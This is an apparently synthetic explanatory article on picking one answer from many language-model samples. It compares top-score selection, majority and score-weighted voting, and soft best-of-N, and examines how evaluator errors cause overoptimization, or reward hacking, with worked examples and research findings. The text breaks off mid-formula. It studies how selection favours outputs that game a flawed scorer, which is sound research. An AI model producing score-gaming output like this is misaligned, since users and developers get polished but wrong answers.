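# Voting and top-score selection among AI samples when the evaluator makes errors

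## How can one answer be chosen from many samples?

A large language model writes a response by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, using probabilities it computes at each step, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Developers make use of this by asking the model one question many times and applying a rule that reduces the responses to a single answer. Each full response is a *sample*, and N is the number of samples for one question. Most of the rules rely on a second model, the *evaluator*, to score each sample. Evaluators make mistakes, and the rules differ a good deal in how much harm a mistake can do.

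### Why draw more than one sample

Even on easy questions a model's answers vary. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported on a Google DeepMind test that measures how often a model gets easy questions right every single time, and the best model on it reached 92.4 percent. On harder questions the variation becomes useful. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Then at least one of N samples is correct with probability

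$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples of the probability that at least one sample is correct. If each sample has probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the figure for ten samples is 97 percent; with p = 0.1 and fifty samples, it is 99.5 percent. So a model that gets a question wrong nine times in ten will almost certainly produce the right answer somewhere in a batch of fifty, but the selection method still has to find it.

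The formula holds for one question at a time, and it overestimates a model's chance of success when people plug in an average over a whole benchmark. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for information over many steps, reports on an agent that was right in about 59 percent of single runs. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of eight independent runs is right, but at least one of eight was right on only 86.7 percent of the questions. Presumably the agent finds some questions easy and hardly ever succeeds on others.

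The samples also have to differ from one another. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0 for a single solution and to 0.7 for a hundred. As they trained their model longer on the same problems, its single guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in a hundred tries peaked early and then fell. Its predictions had become overconfident, and its samples covered too few of the possible solutions.

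### What the evaluator is and why it errs

Papers call the evaluator a reward model or a verifier, depending mostly on how its makers trained it. One way is to use preference pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, gave it an extra output that produces one number, and trained it to minimise

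$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the post, $y_w$ is the summary that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other summary, r is the score, and σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores much higher than the other. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, training does not determine the zero point of the scale. Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

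The other way is to use correctness labels. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, their collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. They marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. This method needs no human judgement beyond an answer key, and the scores have a natural scale from 0 to 1. Some evaluators instead score every step of a solution, so a developer has to combine the step scores into one number, for instance by taking the lowest.

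Both kinds of training introduce errors. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that marking by the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. They also found that a large model judged by a small verifier did better than a small model judged by a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics rather than checking the work thoroughly. Preference labels are noisy because people disagree. In the summarisation project, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues added that their reward model had limited capacity and had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

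They also found a bias toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, but a bias toward length raises the score of every long sample. Averaging does not remove such a *shared error*, which is an error common to many samples or many evaluators.

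### Four rules

We call the samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and their scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Each sample $y_i$ ends in a final answer $a_i$, such as the number at the end of a solution. This answer is the part we can compare across samples.

*Top-score selection*, which most papers call best-of-N, returns the sample with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = y_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i r_i$$

Stiennon and colleagues used top-score selection in 2020 as a simple way to get high-scoring summaries. A year later, Cobbe and colleagues applied it to math problems, returning the top-ranked of 100 solutions. With the full training set, their 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

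*Majority vote*, or self-consistency, does without an evaluator and returns the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket counts 1 when sample i gives answer a and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the winner does not need half the votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the rule in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They suspected that several lines of reasoning can lead to the one right answer to a hard problem, while faulty reasoning is less likely to produce the same wrong answer twice. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent without further training.

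The hunch can fail. Most of the samples may be wrong and a minority sound, and that was the worry of Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. Their remedy was the *score-weighted vote*, which adds up the scores behind each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\, r_i$$

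Summing the weights matters because an average ignores how often each answer appeared, so an answer that appeared thirty times has no advantage over one that appeared once. Wang and colleagues had also tried weights, but took them from the language model's own probability for each response, adjusted for length. Summing those weights gave PaLM-540B 74.1 percent on GSM8K, while averaging them gave 22.1 percent.

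The newest of the four, *soft best-of-N*, draws one sample at random and favours the high scores:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The number β sets how strongly the rule favors high-scoring samples. At β = 0 every sample has the same chance of being chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches top-score selection. Verdun and colleagues introduced the rule in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), using a temperature λ equal to 1/β. They wanted a way to adjust the balance between leaving the model's output unchanged and maximizing the score.

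### Ten samples, three winners

Take one question and ten samples. Answer A is correct; B and C are wrong.

| Answer | Scores | Samples | Total score | Soft best-of-N, β = 2 | Soft best-of-N, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 4 | 2.50 | 44% | 1% |
| B | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 5 | 2.00 | 35% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 21% | 99% |

Top-score selection returns C because the evaluator gave one sample too high a score. The majority vote returns B, five votes to four. The score-weighted vote returns A, because A's four samples have decent scores and B's five have poor ones. The answer from soft best-of-N can vary from run to run. At β = 2 it is most likely to return A, but it still returns a wrong answer more than half the time. At β = 20 it is practically the same as top-score selection.

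This example was built to make the rules disagree, so it isn't evidence that the weighted vote is the best of them. Small changes would make another rule win. If 1 is added to every score, for instance, the totals become 6.50 for A, 7.00 for B and 1.95 for C, and the weighted vote returns B. Yet the addition is harmless for an evaluator that learned from preference pairs, because only the differences between scores mattered in its training. Top-score selection and soft best-of-N are unaffected. Anyone who adds up scores therefore has to decide what a score of zero means, which the other rules don't require.

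### Where developers use selection

*Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) describes drawing several responses as a standard way to improve a language model, and names voting and best-of-N as two ways to use them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) also treats best-of-N as common practice, but warns that a larger N can amplify errors in the scores.

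Companies have said less about their products than about their benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives figures for a majority vote and a learned scoring model. With the scoring model and the equivalent of 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but Anthropic did not offer the method in the model it released. At the end of that year, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced a mode for Google's paying subscribers that explores several hypotheses in parallel, but did not explain how the mode chooses one.

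In the search-agent experiments of *Beyond Confidence*, the evaluator scored each run by how well the retrieved documents supported it. With eight runs per question, the score-weighted vote was right 74.0 percent of the time, top-score selection 69.3 percent and a simple majority 67.3 percent. All three rules used the same runs, so the choice of rule alone accounted for the gap of almost seven points between the best and the worst. Programming agents need a different way of voting, because two correct edits to a program rarely match word for word. The research group Stanford Scaling Intelligence had a model write ten candidate edits for each software issue, along with tests for them. The test results were used as votes to narrow the ten edits to three, and a further model-driven step chose among those.

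Selection can also produce training data. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers had a model rewrite summaries using human comments, kept the best of several rewrites of each summary, and fine-tuned a model on them. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51 percent of the time, plus or minus 5 points. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes best-of-N as a widely used way to supplement or replace reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself toward higher scores. A selection mistake probably does more harm in training than in answering, since the next model learns from it.

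### Two sources of error

A wrong final answer can come from the evaluator or from the sampling model. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of error for top-score selection. The rule succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct samples is above the highest score among the wrong ones. This depends on how many of the N samples are correct, which the sampling model determines, and on how far the scores of correct samples lie above the scores of wrong ones, which the evaluator determines. On one mathematics question in the paper, a small model was right 30 percent of the time. Top-score selection raised this considerably, but the success rate stayed below 80 percent even for large N, because the scores of correct and wrong samples overlapped.

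Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, quantify each source. For the evaluator, they use the mean squared error between its score and the true quality over the model's own samples. For the sampling model, they use the *coverage coefficient*, which measures how rare good answers are. When there is one correct answer, the coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of that answer. If the ten samples above reflect the model's real probabilities, A has probability 0.4 and the coefficient is 2.5. If true quality is 1 for A and 0 for the other answers, the evaluator's mean squared error is 0.23.

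Which rule works better depends on where the evaluator's errors fall as well as on their average size. Suppose a second evaluator gives every correct sample 0.52 and every wrong one 0.48. Its mean squared error is also 0.23, but top-score selection now returns A, and the weighted vote returns B by 2.40 to 2.08. The first evaluator made one very large error, on C, while the second scores every sample too close to 0.5.

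B beat A by one vote in ten samples. The model may favour B, in which case more samples would make B's lead more secure. Or it may favour A, and the ten samples happened to favour B, which more samples would correct. A developer cannot tell which from the ten samples alone. A developer can also change which answer the model favours, for example by varying the prompt. Li and colleagues took majority votes over 100 samples on GSM8K, with no evaluator involved. The vote was right 76.7 percent of the time when all 100 samples came from one prompt, and 80.0 percent of the time when five different prompts supplied 20 each.

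Their comparison of the rules shows that both the vote count and the evaluator's scores carry useful information. With davinci, an early GPT-3 model that usually got GSM8K problems wrong, the majority vote scored 21.3 percent and top-score selection 27.0 percent, so even an imperfect evaluator improved on counting. With the much stronger code-davinci-002, the majority vote scored 80.0 percent and top-score selection only 65.9 percent, because the count already held most of the information and top-score selection ignored it. The weighted vote scored highest with both models, at 30.6 and 82.3 percent.

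## Why does picking the highest score magnify the evaluator's errors?

Top-score selection picks the sample with the highest of N scores. That score rises as a developer draws more samples, and the evaluator's errors do the most harm among the highest scores. With few samples, the evaluator's good judgements usually improve the selection more than its mistakes harm it. This can reverse as the number of samples grows, so that the selected sample's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization* or reward hacking.

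### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this *winner's curse* to top-score selection, with samples in place of bidders.

If all the samples are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single score is right on average. But the highest of ten scores is about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest of a hundred is about 2.5 points too high. Picking the top-scoring sample does the developer no harm in this case, because any other sample would have been just as good, but its score is a poor estimate of its quality.

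Now let quality vary between samples too, independently of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a sample with score s in this case. If μ is the average quality and the errors average zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

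If quality and the evaluator's error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, on average half of a sample's lead in score reflects higher quality. The highest of ten scores is about 2.2 points above average, and that sample's quality is about 1.1 points above average. With a hundred samples, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Both the overestimate and the quality of the chosen sample grow with the number of samples. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise cannot make quality fall as the score rises. If quality does fall, the evaluator must be making another kind of error.

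### One bad sample in a hundred

Suppose 1 percent of a model's samples are wrong but outscore every correct one, perhaps because the evaluator overrates their style. Top-score selection fails whenever a batch of $N$ samples contains one of these, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. Suppose also that half of all samples are correct, and that the evaluator correctly scores the remaining 49 percent below every correct one. Selection then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct sample and no overrated ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.49^N$.

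| N | Batch contains an overrated sample | Top-score selection is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% |

Success peaks at N = 6. Up to that point, extra samples help mainly by making it more likely that the batch contains a correct one. After that, the batch almost always contains a correct sample, and extra samples mostly increase the chance that the evaluator overrates an incorrect one.

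This evaluator is excellent by the usual test, since it scores a randomly picked correct sample above a randomly picked wrong one 98 percent of the time. In a majority vote, the overrated samples would supply only about one vote in a hundred, however large N became.

### Quality at each score rank

The same reasoning works for any evaluator. We can replace each score with its *quantile* u, the share of the model's samples for that question that score lower. For example, a sample at u = 0.99 outscores 99 percent of the model's samples. Q(u) is the average true quality of samples at quantile u, and V(N) is the expected quality of the sample that top-score selection returns.

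If no two samples tie, the quantiles of random samples spread evenly between 0 and 1. A sample at quantile u therefore outscores one other sample with probability u, and all N − 1 others with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples may be the winner, which contributes a factor of N:

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

V(N) is a weighted average of quality over the score ranks, and N sets the weights. At N = 1 every rank counts equally, so V(1) is the model's average quality. As N grows, the weight shifts toward the highest ranks, and at N = 64 nearly half of it falls on the top 1 percent of scores. In the example above, Q is 0 up to u = 0.49, 1 from there up to u = 0.99, and 0 after that, so the integral again gives $0.99^N - 0.49^N$. Khalaf and colleagues had already worked with this formula, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) drew further consequences from it in *Whether or Where?*.

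As a result, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or rescaling the scores in any other way that preserves their order, changes neither Q nor V. A developer therefore cannot fix overoptimization by recalibrating the scores for a question, because the same sample would still come first.

The formula also shows why a good test result can be misleading. Tests of evaluators usually report an average over many pairs of samples, most of them in the middle of the score range. When N is large, the selected sample almost never comes from the middle. Its quality depends on the *score tail*, the highest scores the evaluator gives.

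### When another sample makes things worse

Going from N to N + 1 samples changes the result only if the new sample outscores the best one so far. For any rank u, the best one so far lies below u with probability $u^N$, and the new one lies above it with probability 1 − u. Gui and colleagues use this to write the value of one more sample as

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall of Q at rank u. The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is never negative, so if Q never falls, an extra sample never hurts on average. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is the 91st percentile for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. Quality can therefore fall with N only if Q turns down somewhere, and at large N a downturn matters only if it lies near the top.

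Khalaf and colleagues prove that expected quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may keep improving, keep declining, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. If samples are correct only when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.999th, the top-scoring sample is correct 61 percent of the time at N = 3, 7 percent at N = 30, and about 94.5 percent near N = 4,650, after which accuracy keeps declining. Accuracy therefore peaks twice, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does hold when Q, the true quality at each score, has at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues prove a more general version, in which V(N), the expected quality of the top-scoring sample, never has more turning points than Q.

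The single-peak condition seems plausible for one question, but it can fail for an average over many. If Q peaks early on easy questions and late on hard ones, the average may rise and fall several times. Where the condition holds, a developer can in principle find the best N easily by raising N step by step until Q stops rising. This search requires some samples of known quality. Khalaf and colleagues use a similar search to tune β in soft best-of-N.

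### Which errors turn the curve down

Whether Q starts to fall depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a sample's score is its quality plus an independent error. A very high score can come from a good sample with a large error, or from a worse sample with an even larger one. If the larger error is much rarer than the smaller one, the sample is probably good.

Each extra point makes a Gaussian error rarer by a growing factor. Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, become rarer by a constant factor with each point. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those with a Student-t distribution, the factor shrinks toward 1. An error of 30 points is then almost as likely as one of 29, and a score of 30 provides very little information about quality.

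The table shows this for a model that is right half the time. Correct samples have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0, and the evaluator's errors have a scale of 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Type of error | Chance of being correct at score 3 | At score 10 | Top-score selection as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | over 99.9% | keeps improving |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | levels off at 73% |
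| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | improves, then returns to 50% |
| Gaussian, twice as large on wrong samples | 45% | almost 0% | improves, then falls toward 0% |

The last column follows from theorems that Gui and colleagues prove for any quality measure with an upper and a lower limit. With heavy-tailed errors, the benefit of selection disappears as the batch grows, until the selected sample is on average no better than one picked at random. If errors are larger on bad samples, the result can be worse than a random pick, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad samples, even if good samples score higher on average. The evaluator in the last row ranks about two pairs in three correctly, yet picking the top score from a very large batch would nearly always return a wrong answer.

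Even if an evaluator's errors are nearly always Gaussian and only very rarely heavy-tailed, V(N) still ends at the unselected average, though it takes a larger N to get there. If all the errors are Gaussian, improvement still takes many samples. For quality on a continuous scale, the gap to the best possible answer shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, so halving the gap left at N = 10 takes something like 10,000 samples.

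However, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that top-score selection can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if the tail of the correct samples dominates. The outcome depends on which samples fill the top ranks, which cannot be determined from the overall spread of the scores.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with N up to 512 and 20,000 simulated batches per setting. When errors followed a Student-t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, the selected sample's quality eventually fell as N grew, at every level of evaluator quality they tried. A better evaluator delayed and reduced the fall. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 30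 degrees of freedom, quality had not fallen by N = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually must. When errors were larger on bad samples, quality still fell 0.6 standard deviations from its peak with an evaluator that ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

### Early measurements of the fall

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because small differences in quality take many labels to detect. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, let a large evaluator with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. They treated its scores as the true quality and used its preferences to train smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected samples with the small evaluators and looked up the winners' scores from the large one. The true score rose at first and later fell, and for top-score selection it followed

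$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here R is the gain in true score over a single sample, and d measures how far selection shifts the output from what the model would ordinarily write. d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets the rate at which overoptimization reduces it, so R peaks at d = a/(2b).

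They chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it with a run up to N = 60,000. Because d grows very slowly, this extrapolated only from a d of about 2.4 to about 3.2. Still, they had fixed the formula before seeing the new data.

Larger evaluators had a smaller b, so selecting by their scores led to less overoptimization. More training data also helped, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger sampling model gained less from selection but did not overoptimize noticeably more.

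Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to samples unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, an evaluator may learn to reward length no matter how long the answer gets. This mistake rarely matters for ordinary samples, but a large batch may well contain an answer that is far too long, and picking the highest score will tend to select it.

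The experiment's main weakness is that it used a model's score as the "true" quality. Any error the large evaluator shared with the small ones counted as quality, so the real fall in quality could be larger than the measured one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). A 70-billion-parameter evaluator supplied the true scores, and the evaluators they tested had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts, found the number of responses to choose from, N, that gave the highest average true quality, and examined how that peak depended on M, the number of comparisons in the evaluator's training data.

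The peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as M, the number of comparisons, went from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest evaluator, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent. Either way, extra data raises the peak slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In their simplified model, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and no selection method can gain more than picking the best of those would. Since log N roughly measures how strongly top-score selection optimizes the score, log N should grow about as fast as log M. Faster growth risks overoptimization with no prospect of further gain.

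Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 12,600 responses per prompt and very small evaluators of about 44 million parameters. With some evaluators, the true score rose and then fell as N grew. Others disagreed with the true score from the start, so it was best not to select at all. Khattar and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found the same problem in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

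### How often it happens

Several of these experiments used small evaluators, very large batches or both, so they show that a fall can happen but give little evidence of how common it is. Gui and colleagues looked for such falls in public data on five tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions, and programming. The data held 32 responses to each prompt, from four models released in 2024. They tested 13 learned evaluators on each task, for a total of 65 task-evaluator pairs.

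In six of the pairs, all of them in programming, the four highest-scoring responses were worse on average than the full set of 32, and therefore worse than a random pick.

| Evaluator | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
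| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in the share of correct answers, which peaked at N = 2 and was 0.059 lower by N = 32 (95 percent interval 0.018 to 0.100). For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, selection lowered that share from the start. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the harm. The evidence for the remaining two evaluators is weaker.

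Most pairs showed no such failure. In these 59 pairs, which included every pair outside programming, the four top-scoring responses were at least as good as the average.

A second experiment, with a larger N, supports the same conclusion. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 grade-school math problems and scored them with four evaluators. They found no statistically clear fall when the evaluators received both the question and the answer.

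Performance did fall when the evaluator Tulu-3 8B received the competition answers without the questions. It peaked at N = 4 and had dropped 6 points by N = 256. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the drop shrank to less than a point and was no longer statistically clear. The unfamiliar format therefore probably caused part of the drop, which fits the explanation Gao and colleagues gave for the fall in their own data.

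In programming, the wrong answers with top scores looked more polished than other wrong answers. They were about 13 percent longer and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include documentation. An evaluator might reward these features without checking whether the program works, though Gui and colleagues do not claim that the features caused the high scores.

The failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Eurus-RM-7B scored them, Llama 3 8B's top-scoring programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than its average, while Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 12.7 points less often than its own average. A developer who changes the sampling model should therefore test the evaluator again.

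The data give little evidence that developers need a special test of the score tail. Gui and colleagues used half of each dataset to measure the tail and choose a limit on N, and the other half to see whether the limit helped. The tail measure ranked a case where the limit helped above a case where it didn't 98.3 percent of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy, the share of pairs that an evaluator orders correctly, did so 97.2 percent of the time, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

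This may be because all six evaluators in the table of failures ranked programs about as well as a coin toss or worse, so the ordinary test was enough to detect their failures. None of them combined good rank accuracy with a bad tail, like the evaluator in the 1 percent example, though such an evaluator is possible in theory.

Both measures require samples whose correctness is known. A developer can compute the spread of the top scores without labels, but that spread did not predict failures. Where the tail measure was negative, limiting N raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points. The average gain across all 65 pairs was 0.9 points, because most pairs needed no limit.

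These results hold only for the values of N that Gui and colleagues tested, 32 in the public data and 256 in the mathematics experiment. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a fixed N can rule out a drop in the success rate at larger N, because a fault may affect only scores so high that small batches seldom contain them. A fault confined to the top 0.1 percent of scores can lower the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000.

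## When does the most common answer turn out to be right?

A majority vote uses no evaluator, so an evaluator's mistakes cannot affect it. A large enough vote will almost certainly return the answer the sampling model is most likely to give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied majority decisions. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann set out its assumptions in *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). A jury chooses between two options, one of them correct. Every juror has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized jury becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and this probability approaches 1.

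How fast the majority's accuracy rises with more voters depends on p, the probability that each voter is right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that with p = 0.6 the majority is right 75.3 percent of the time with 11 voters, 92.6 percent with 51 and 97.9 percent with 101. With p = 0.51, the majority is right only 73.7 percent of the time even with 1,001 voters.

The approach to 1 follows from the law of large numbers. As the jury grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, and p is more than half. To see why each enlargement helps, suppose 2n + 1 jurors have voted and two more arrive. They can change the result only if the winning side led by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) gives the net effect as

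$$P_{n+1}(p)-P_n(p)=\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{n+1}\,(2p-1)$$

where $P_n(p)$ is the probability that a majority of 2n + 1 votes is right. Only the last factor can be negative. Two more votes therefore help if p is above one half, hurt if it is below, and make no difference at exactly one half. Liu also shows that, when a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. On a yes-or-no question, then, a second sample adds nothing to the first.

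### The correct answer only has to come first

Most questions have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options, assuming that the voters choose independently and that each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. They proved that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and that its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

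The correct option can win with far less than half the votes. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter has a 30 percent chance of picking the correct option and chances of 20, 20, 20 and 10 percent of picking the four wrong ones. The correct option wins outright 36.0 percent of the time with 11 voters, 65.3 percent with 51 and 98.0 percent with 301.

The correct option can be more likely to win than any other and still win less than half the time. If each voter has a 34 percent chance of picking the correct option and a 33 percent chance of picking each of two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright only 33.8 percent of the time with 51 voters and 48.9 percent with 1,001.

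Whether voting helps also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In an example based on one of Liu's theorems, a model is right 40 percent of the time. If its other samples all give the same wrong answer, the vote's accuracy falls toward zero as N grows. If they split evenly between two wrong answers, at 30 percent each, the vote's accuracy rises toward 100 percent. With three samples and random tie-breaking, the vote is already right 35.2 percent of the time in the first case and 42.4 percent in the second.

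This makes precise Wang and colleagues' hunch that voting works because faulty reasoning leads to scattered answers. It also suggests that voting works more easily on open-ended problems, where wrong answers can spread over many numbers, than on multiple-choice tests, where they are limited to three or four options.

### How many votes a lead requires

The quantity that decides a large vote is the *vote margin*, the model's probability of giving the correct answer minus its probability of giving the most common wrong one. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, write it as

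$$\Delta = p(y)-\max_{a\neq y}p(a)$$

where y is the correct answer and a runs over the wrong ones. A positive margin means that the correct answer wins in the long run.

Take a correct answer with probability 0.4 and a rival with probability 0.3. Each new sample raises the correct answer's lead by one with probability 0.4, lowers it by one with probability 0.3, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average change is 0.1, which is the margin, and the variance is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1² = 0.69. After N samples the expected lead is 0.1N, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.69N}$. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve, the chance that it is positive is

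$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{p+q-\Delta^2}}\right)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities of the correct answer and the rival, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The correct answer beats this rival about 73 percent of the time with 25 samples, 89 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 400.

The more probable answer's expected lead over its rival grows in proportion to the number of samples, N, but the random variation in that lead grows only as the square root of N. Halving the gap between the two probabilities therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The more probable answer needs about 190 samples to beat its rival 95 percent of the time when the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, and about 21,000 when they are 0.40 and 0.39.

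The correct answer's chance of winning depends on more than its margin, because a lead is less noisy when both answers are rare. A correct answer at 15 percent against a rival at 5 percent has the same margin of 0.1, yet it beats that rival about 99 percent of the time with 100 samples. Having several rivals makes it harder to win. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and 51 voters, the correct answer beats any given rival about 80 percent of the time, but List and Goodin found that it wins the whole vote outright only 66.6 percent of the time. Part of that gap exists because they count every tie as a failure.

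### When a wrong answer leads

If the probabilities are swapped, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4. The same calculation then gives the correct answer a 27 percent chance of getting more votes than the wrong one with 25 samples, 11 percent with 100 and under 1 percent with 400. A single sample would be right 30 percent of the time, so on this question a developer who pays for 400 samples and takes a vote gets a much worse result than one who returns the first sample.

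Li and Long prove that when the margin is positive, the chance of a wrong result from voting shrinks exponentially as the number of samples N grows. When the margin is negative, the chance of a right result shrinks exponentially instead. They call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer.

In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate the error that more samples can remove from the error that they cannot. They treat an answer's share of the vote as an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. For the correct answer, with probability p under the model, the expected squared error of that estimate is

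$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+(1-p)^2$$

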